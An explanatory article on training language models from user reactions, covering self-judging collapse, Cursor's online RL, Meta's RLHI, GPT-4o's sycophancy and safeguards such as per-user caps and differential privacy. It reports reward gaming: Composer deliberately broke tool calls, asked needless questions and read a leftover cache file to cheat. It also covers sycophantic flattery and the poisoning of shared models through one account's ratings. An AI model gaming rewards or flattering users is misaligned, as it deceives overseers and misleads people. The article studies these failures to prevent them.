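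The score mainly reflects whether the model buys anything. Before training, the model bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After 14 days of learning from true successes, it bought something on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model that "collapsed" had stopped buying. The store experiments therefore show how a model gains and loses a routine, but they provide little evidence about how it learns a person's taste.

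Kongsilp compared five judges. The table also includes runs without any training.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulator chose, so there is no wording to misread | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The model's review of its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
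| Self-judgment with feedback | The same review, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Separate reader | The request and the user's reaction, but not the purchase | 39.7, 22.5 and 45.1 (three versions, in later experiments) |
| No training | | 14.2 |

Judging by the true outcome gives an upper bound, but a real assistant rarely knows that outcome. The true-outcome runs also had no retries, which may account for part of their lead. When any other judge rejected a purchase, the model tried again with a hint, and DPO trained it to prefer a successful retry to the failed attempt.

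### Self-judging models improved, then declined

By day 7, models that judged themselves averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, while models that used the true outcome averaged 62. By day 14, all nine self-judging runs had fallen below their day-7 scores. Kongsilp followed five other self-judging runs with user feedback for a year. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at an average of 5, with three at zero. The one year-long run that used the true outcome ended at 61.

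Kongsilp tried to prevent the decline by lowering the learning rate over time and freezing old adapters while adding new ones, but scores still fell from around 50 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14.

Larger training runs without users show a similar rise and fall. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for giving the answer that most of its attempts at a mathematics problem reached. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers. In nearly all the settings they tried, the reward later kept rising while accuracy fell. They explain that such rewards reinforce the answers the model is already most likely to give, which helps only if its confident answers tend to be right.

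### Polite thanks for a failed purchase

A separate reader avoids this problem because nightly training can't change it. Kongsilp's reader was another 0.6-billion-parameter model with fixed weights. The first version worked with a simulated user who reacted plainly and said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. It accepted at most seven lessons per run in two weeks, yet four of the five runs scored between 34 and 59.

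In the next experiment, the simulated user behaved more like a real person, sometimes settling for a poor result or giving up politely. Kongsilp also built a new reader, trained on a larger model's labels. Two of the five runs with this reader reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, the model had bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence, so the model was trained on the failed attempt.

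Kongsilp's third version scores a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. On reactions recorded in the previous experiment, this stricter reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. It also missed more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the older version. This wasn't an independent test, because Kongsilp designed the stricter reader after seeing the failures and put a near copy of the loafers example in its labelling guide.

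With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the upper bound of 63. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their lessons were real successes.

The cause of this fading is unknown. These runs gained about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was the judge. At that rate, a lesson would stay in the nightly training data for about three weeks instead of two days, so the model may have overfitted to a few old attempts. However, the first reader's runs had even fewer lessons and did not fade during their full 14 days. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether having so few lessons is enough to cause the decline.

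### Why one false lesson can do so much damage

On the first night, runs with a separate reader had at most six lessons, so one failed attempt could make up much of the training data. Seven of the 20 runs trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. A provider that pools feedback from many users can dilute a false lesson, as Cursor's repeated updates presumably do, but one person's daily batch is too small for that.

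Kongsilp also compared 97 two-week runs under all the judges. Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed). Without the true-outcome runs, the correlation was −0.61. This evidence is weaker than the first-night comparison because a model that has already collapsed can only supply failures, which makes the correlation partly circular.

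That circularity is also how errors compound. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction $a$ of successful attempts and a fraction $f$ of failed ones. If a share $s$ of the day's attempts succeed, the share of failures among the lessons is

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{a s + f(1-s)}$$

The table uses 30 attempts a day, with $a = 12\%$ and $f = 1\%$, which are close to the stricter reader's rates in the store.

| Attempts that succeed | Lessons per day | Failures among the lessons |
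|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 43% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 80% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. But as the model gets worse, it produces fewer successes to learn from and more failures that the judge might accept by mistake, so the next update is more likely to do harm. A model that is just starting out has the same problem, which makes the first nights especially risky.

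*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of letting bad examples into the training data more directly, in an experiment without users. A model wrote small programming tasks and trained to predict the programs' output. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71% under all three reward combinations tested. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tested, even when the reward was based on the true output.

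Pu and colleagues then let through a few of the rejected tasks while rewarding the model for agreeing with itself. Admitting 5% of them widened the gap between this reward and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test tasks fell only when the filter let through many more, so training can start to go wrong well before regular testing reveals it.

Small amounts of data aren't always dangerous, though. In He and colleagues' experiments, training sets of 128 problems or fewer never led to collapse, even when the set had 32 problems and the majority answer was wrong for almost all of them. They suspect that the model memorized those problems without changing much else. But in the store, every request ends with the same step, so learning not to buy affects all of them.

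### When the user can't see the result

A user's reactions can't reveal errors the user doesn't know about, even to a reader that interprets them perfectly. Kongsilp showed this with τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database. The simulated customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation. Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it had done wrongly or not at all. The stricter reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures. A shopkeeper can likewise see that an apology is too long, but may thank an assistant for a refund that never went through.

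With these lessons, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the exam fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The smaller model's rate fell from 21% to 15%.

Using the true outcome didn't prevent a decline here either, and both models ended at 13% even though all their lessons were correct. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where small models succeed most often. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but dropped from 32% to 10% on phone support, which it never practiced. Forgetting can be useful, as when self-distillation let a model drop an old style after its user's taste reversed, but here the model lost skills its users still needed. Learning only from successes may therefore hurt a model on one user's new tasks by narrowing it to what it already does well.

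These results are less certain than those from the store. Each condition had only three runs, and Kongsilp didn't run an untrained model for the full 30 days as a comparison. The gap between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. Larger models may be better at judging themselves and forget less, so the results don't show how quickly a leading chatbot would decline.

### Learning from real people

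*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated training on people's reactions worked well. A person described abstract shapes, and a model with eight billion parameters had to select the right ones. The feedback for training came from the person's follow-up messages, which the original version of the model checked for signs of approval or complaint. Over six rounds in four weeks, the success rate rose from 31% to 82%. When people used the starting model again at the end, it succeeded 33% of the time, so the improvement didn't come from people learning to give better instructions.

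Several conditions were more favorable than in Kongsilp's experiments. People could see which shapes the model had selected, and each round supplied about 330 games from many workers. Fewer than 10% of the reactions the system classified as positive were actually negative. The best version also restarted training each round on all the data accepted so far, so damage to one round's weights didn't carry over to the next.

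A version that used KTO and kept updating the previous round's model got worse and began to produce invalid commands. KTO also learned from negative feedback, which the best version ignored, so repeated updating may not be the reason. The experiment measured success only at this game, and Chen and colleagues think the models probably lost some of their other abilities.

### How noisy are reactions in ordinary chats?

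Clear approval is rare in ordinary conversations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot users. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. At that rate, a user with 30 requests a day would express approval about once every three days, even less often than Kongsilp's stricter reader found. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback. By that definition, more than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, most of it still negative.

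Some clear reactions are also misleading. Users complain when a model correctly refuses harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with them. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 unjustified complaints about refusals in a dataset of about 186,000 labels. Without this correction, their reward model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A few hundred errors can therefore matter even in a large dataset if they are all biased in the same direction. Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

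Studies differ on how useful this feedback is for training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained two older seven-billion-parameter models on the new versions. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised the score of one model, Vicuna, from 6.53 to 6.68 on short questions but lowered it from 28.7 to 24.5 on longer, harder ones. Training with KTO on whether each reaction was positive or negative also gave mixed results.

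Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual evaluations fail to show the benefit of user feedback. They asked models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of resolved problems from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it just 34% to 54% of the time, so a developer who relies on such a judge could miss a real improvement.

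The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators. The check agreed with them much better on answers with planted errors, where feedback also helped, raising the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured revisions within a conversation and didn't update any weights, so their results don't show that the improvement would last.

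They also asked a language model which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected only 47.9%. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction helps that person, but the next user may want meat.

### Limiting what each reaction can change

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a method called SLIFT that separates the parts of a reaction before training. Suppose the shopkeeper replies to the gushing apology: "We aren't offering a discount. Make it two sentences. Also, write me a slogan." SLIFT sorts each part by its relation to the original request:

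- "Fix" covers anything that every valid answer must satisfy, such as not inventing a discount.
- "Spec" covers a preference that some valid answers meet and others don't, such as the two-sentence limit.
- "Null" covers parts that give no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as the request for a slogan.

One adapter, the Generalist, learns the fixes as default behavior. It builds on SDPO, which compares the model's predictions with and without the user's follow-up in view. For each token of the old answer, training minimizes

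$$\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_H) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_B)$$

- $p_G$ gives the Generalist's probabilities for the next token, without the feedback in view.
- $p_H$ gives the original model's probabilities with only the fixes in view.
- $p_B$ gives the original model's probabilities without any feedback.
- $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the Generalist to its original behavior.

A second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the user's preferences. It takes a new request and the Generalist's answer as input, then either keeps the answer or suggests a change. If the user prefers a two-sentence apology, the Specialist can shorten similar apologies without shortening every answer.

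Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback. The average score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for SDPO trained on whole follow-ups. With a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, sending both fixes and preferences through the Generalist lowered the score by about two points.

The Specialist also has to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. After training on 15,000 reactions from real conversations, the Ministral model followed instructions correctly on 69.7% of prompts in a standard test, up from about 66% before training. When Li and colleagues trained the Specialist only on examples that needed a change, the figure dropped to 57.6%.

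Real reactions produced modest gains overall, probably in part because they were harder to use. Feedback was specific and actionable enough to use fully in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Kongsilp's results with simulated users may therefore be optimistic too.

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT for two rounds of updates, a shorter test than Kongsilp's. Scores improved in both rounds, but Kongsilp's self-judging models also improved at first. SLIFT also limits a change by the kind of request, regardless of who is asking. If a provider trained a shared Specialist on one shopkeeper's reactions, another shopkeeper with a similar request could get the first one's two-sentence apology.

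## How do companies turn many users' sessions into updates of one model?

Companies pool feedback from many people, train the shared weights on it and test the new model before release. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has done this several times a day. Pooling averages out individual quirks but keeps any bias that most users share, which is partly why a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In a large pool, one session has almost no effect on what the model learns about common subjects, but it can determine what the model learns about a rare one.

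### Cursor Tab: learning when not to make a suggestion

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action after every keystroke, and the programmer can accept its suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Each acceptance or rejection is implicit feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains on this feedback. At the time, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

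A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion is therefore worth showing if it has a 40% chance of acceptance, but not if it has a 10% chance. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether Tab can jump to another place in the code.

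The training method's calculations are only valid for actions that the current model chose, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions to it, called "on-policy" data. Release and collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

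Such frequent updates need a huge number of users. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 25% to 26% takes about 30,000 suggestions from each version. Tab receives that many requests in under ten seconds, though not every request leads to a suggestion. One programmer who sees 200 suggestions a day would need most of a year to test both versions.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

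*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on its own. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but they can simulate a computer much more accurately than the person using it. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

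Cursor starts each cycle with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of its model. It converts the users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If it finds no significant decline, it releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor also ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. With Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest for such a large amount of feedback. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and write that it takes large batches to see progress. They give no margins of error, and the tests may partly measure the same reactions that Cursor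 uses as rewards.

Composer also found two ways to game its reward:

- **Broken commands.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make such calls deliberately, since a discarded example brought no penalty. Cursor now counts them as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code that it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the falling number of edits and changed the reward.

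Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who need working code will complain. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users really want. A programmer often finds out within an hour that code doesn't work, but someone who receives flattering advice may never object.

Cursor's later announcements concern other parts of training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, a single reward for a long task does little to show which of hundreds of steps went wrong. The company therefore inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the faulty step and uses it in training much as SDPO uses a user's follow-up message. Composer 2.5 also found new ways to cheat on artificial tasks, in one case recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

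In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* presented a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and agents. Sessions take longer to affect the shared weights this way, because they become training data for an entirely new model. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired the company, and in December *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reported that the tool was now called Grok Build. No newer test results for the five-hour cycle are known.

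### Meta's experiment with real conversations

Chatbot users rarely show as clearly as programmers whether an answer worked. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model can still learn from them, using WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of all user messages repeated an earlier request and included some feedback, such as asking for more detail. After the fifth message of a conversation, 83% of user messages did.

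Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) has two versions. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites an answer using the user's complaint, and DPO trains it to favor the rewrite over the original. The second version also works for requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst using a written profile of the user. DPO then trains the model to favor the best over the worst. Both versions include the user's profile in the prompt during training, so the model can learn to connect a type of user with a type of answer.

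Jin and colleagues also trained models without the user's feedback or profile, so we can see what the users contributed. The first two columns of results show how often OpenAI's o3 rated the model's answers higher than ChatGPT's original ones when judging for particular WildChat users. The last column shows length-corrected win rates on general requests.

| Training | Overall, for this user | Fit with this user's profile | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
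|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's complaint | 46.3% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the user's complaint | 52.0% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user's profile | 47.9% | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the user's profile | 51.3% | 61.0% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said about the answers. Their feedback mainly helped the model serve the people who gave it. Complaints raised the overall result for the individual user by 5.7 points and profiles raised it by 3.4, but neither added as much as one point on AlpacaEval after correcting for length. Without that correction, complaints added 7.5 points on AlpacaEval.

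Ten people also each compared answers in 50 randomly chosen exchanges, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. This confirms that the models improved, but the participants were judging answers to other people's requests, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of ordinary training.

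The rewriting method worked much better with quality filters. It gained 23.4 points in the user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with them, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. The filters discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues also got better results with filtered data when they trained on 14,000 conversations.

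Training on a few interactions from each of 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users. This fits the earlier calculation, in which extra labels from the same person soon add little information about everyone else.

Users' profiles also show which preferences are shared widely enough to become a model's default. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious and professional tone and only 4.9% a casual one, so a shared model can adopt a serious tone without disappointing many people. But 49.9% wanted long, informative answers and 36.0% wanted concise ones, so either default length would be wrong for a large group.

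Unlike Cursor, Jin and colleagues used a fixed collection of conversations. They also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so the users had been complaining about different text. They expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from reactions to its own answers, but didn't test this.

### How users' thumbs helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

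OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

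Adding a useful reward can have this effect if it gets enough weight. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.20$. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.10, and training makes the model more flattering.

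More users wouldn't have solved the problem, because a larger pool reduces random error but not a bias that users share. Suppose people's immediate ratings overstate the value of flattery by 0.3 on average. With the variances used earlier and one label from each of a million people, the pooled estimate would be 0.3 too high, give or take 0.002. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

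OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had much the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the model based on the positive results.

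The update reached all users on April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

It is hard to say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and research on sycophancy in general is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of models from before and after this kind of training. It argues that a common measure, how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, conflates how strongly the user's opinion influences the model with how firmly the model already held its answer. Training mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answer.

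### How much does one session count in a pool?

Fifty labels in a pool of a million are 0.005% of the data. If training weights every label equally, they also get 0.005% of the weight in the average loss. Hillel and colleagues note that many people consider training on user feedback low-risk partly because they expect pooling to dilute any one person's influence.

The relevant number for a particular request, though, is how many other people have rated similar ones. The table covers the case where all 50 labels concern the same subject.

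| Other users' labels on this subject | The session's share of labels on this subject | The session's share of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 49,950 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 950 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.005% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.005% |

The same session can have a negligible or an extreme effect, depending on other users' labels. Suppose 950 labels from other users are evenly split between plain and gushing apologies, and all 50 from the session favor plain ones. The plain apology then has 525 of 1,000 votes, and the fitted reward gap is $\ln(525/475)$, or about 0.10. If nobody else has rated apologies, all the votes favor the plain one, and no finite gap fits them best.

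Data on other subjects still have some influence on a rare subject, because all subjects share the same weights. But labels on cooking or programming don't contradict a false claim about an obscure company. Hillel and colleagues found that one account's ratings could plant false statements in a shared model.

A rare subject is also where an honest user can help most. A specialist who corrects mistakes about an uncommon machine may be the only person who rates answers about it. From the ratings alone, a provider can't easily tell this specialist from someone who is wrong or lying.

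### Limiting each user's contribution

The simplest safeguard is a cap on how much each user can contribute. Suppose 999 users give ten labels each and one gives 1,000. That user supplies about 9% of the labels. If the provider uses at most 50 labels from anyone, the share falls to 0.5%. The provider can also keep all the labels but give less weight to each label from a very active user.

Limiting the influence of active users can improve the model as well as protect it. *InitGen* (2026) describes a commercial assistant that suggests ways to start an interaction and learns from users' clicks using KTO. Weighting the training examples by how active each user was reduced the imbalance between users, and the click rate on suggestions rose by 5.7% in a live test.

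A cap on each user's labels across the whole pool may not be enough for rare subjects, where one person's 50 labels could still be the only ones. For those subjects, the provider could require several users to agree on a claim before training on it. Caps also require knowing which labels came from the same person, so a provider that removes users' identities from feedback, as Anthropic does, has to apply the cap first or keep an anonymous code for each person. Someone with several accounts can still exceed the cap.

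### Differential privacy: making one user nearly undetectable

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one contribution can change the result. In the user-level version, a contribution is everything that one person supplied. For any set of possible trained models $S$,

$$P(\text{model in } S \text{ with the user's data}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model in } S \text{ without them})$$

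and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can infer about whether the user took part. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a person's session can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% of its previous value. Many practical methods also allow a very small additional probability that this limit fails.

To combine many users' data into one model update, providers commonly compute the weight change that each user's data would cause and shrink any change larger than a fixed length $C$. They then sum the changes and add random noise, for example with a standard deviation of $C$ in every direction. One user can shift the total by at most $C$, which is no larger than typical noise. If 10,000 users all push in the same direction, their combined shift can be 10,000 times as large as the noise, so the model still learns what they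 have in common.

The guarantee in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) covers a single prompt, so it is weaker for a person who contributes several. In the basic form of differential privacy, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up across prompts. A session of 50 prompts, each protected with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, is protected only with $\varepsilon = 5$, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of up to 148.

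A stricter version, local differential privacy, adds randomness before the provider receives the feedback. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines it for a user's complete set of preferences. For any two sets of preferences the user might have, the probabilities of sending a given output can differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which limits what the provider can learn about any individual.

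One method, randomized response, sometimes reverses a label on purpose. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ for a single label, the user's device sends the true choice 73% of the time. If 50 labels share that budget equally, each gets $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and the device sends the true choice only 50.5% of the time. If all 50 labels measure the same preference, sending just one with the full budget would give the provider about 40 times as much information about that preference as sending all 50.

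*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) found in experiments that randomizing only the labels balanced privacy and usefulness better than protecting whole records. But protecting only the labels doesn't hide the prompts, which may be sensitive in a chatbot conversation.

### Federated RLHF: feedback that stays with the user

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, apply it to human feedback. A server sends the current model to $K$ participants, or "clients", which can be individual users or organizations. Each client collects feedback, trains its own copy for a few steps and returns only the change in weights, $\Delta\theta_k$. The server averages the changes:

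$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta\theta_k$$

Every client counts equally, so someone who gives 1,000 labels doesn't automatically have more influence than someone who gives ten. But a client can return an unusually large change. Fan and colleagues assume in their proofs that feedback and training gradients have limited size. Simulations for *Federated Art Chase* (2026), in which participants jointly train a model on drawings, suggest that scaling all updates to the same size limits the effect of a single large one. They also suggest that one person's wrong labels should matter little as long as others contribute correct drawings of the same kind. This protection fails if everyone mislabels the same kind of drawing.

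In tests on movie ratings and reviews, FedRLHF performed about as well as training on pooled data. Keeping feedback on the user's device doesn't guarantee privacy, because a weight change can reveal something about the data that produced it. Fan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy where a formal guarantee is needed.

Companies can also combine clients' updates with a method based on medians instead of averaging them, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. Suppose one client in 1,000 sends an update that would raise a weight by 0.5, and the other updates leave that weight unchanged. The average raises it by 0.0005, while the median doesn't change it. Using the median blocks a harmful update from one user, but it also blocks a correction that nobody else has made.

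### Testing before release

Limits on individual users can't remove a bias that many users share, so the provider also has to test the trained model, as Cursor does. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

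A test helps most when it measures something that training didn't reward. If users' approval is the reward, the provider could check whether the model still corrects a user who is wrong. General tests are less useful for catching narrow errors, because they are unlikely to cover a subject that only one person has rated. To catch these errors, the provider needs to trace which subjects got their feedback from very few users and test the model on them.

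### A limit on bad sessions also limits good ones

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one session on the trained model, whether the session is helpful or harmful. For example, if a test for an improvement has a 5% chance of passing when the provider leaves a session out of training, differential privacy limits how much including that session can raise the chance.

| $\varepsilon$ for each user | Highest possible chance of passing with the session included |
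|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 2.77 | 80% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting one session's effect, the usual target in a power calculation, with a 5% false-positive rate, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.80/0.05) \approx 2.77$. At that setting, a malicious session could also make a harmful outcome up to 16 times as likely. Any $\varepsilon$ high enough for one good session to make a large difference also lets a bad session make one.

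The provider needs information from outside the session to treat the two differently. If a user reports that the model invents discounts, an employee can reproduce the error, write a test for it and create new training examples. The correction then no longer depends on the weight of that user's labels.
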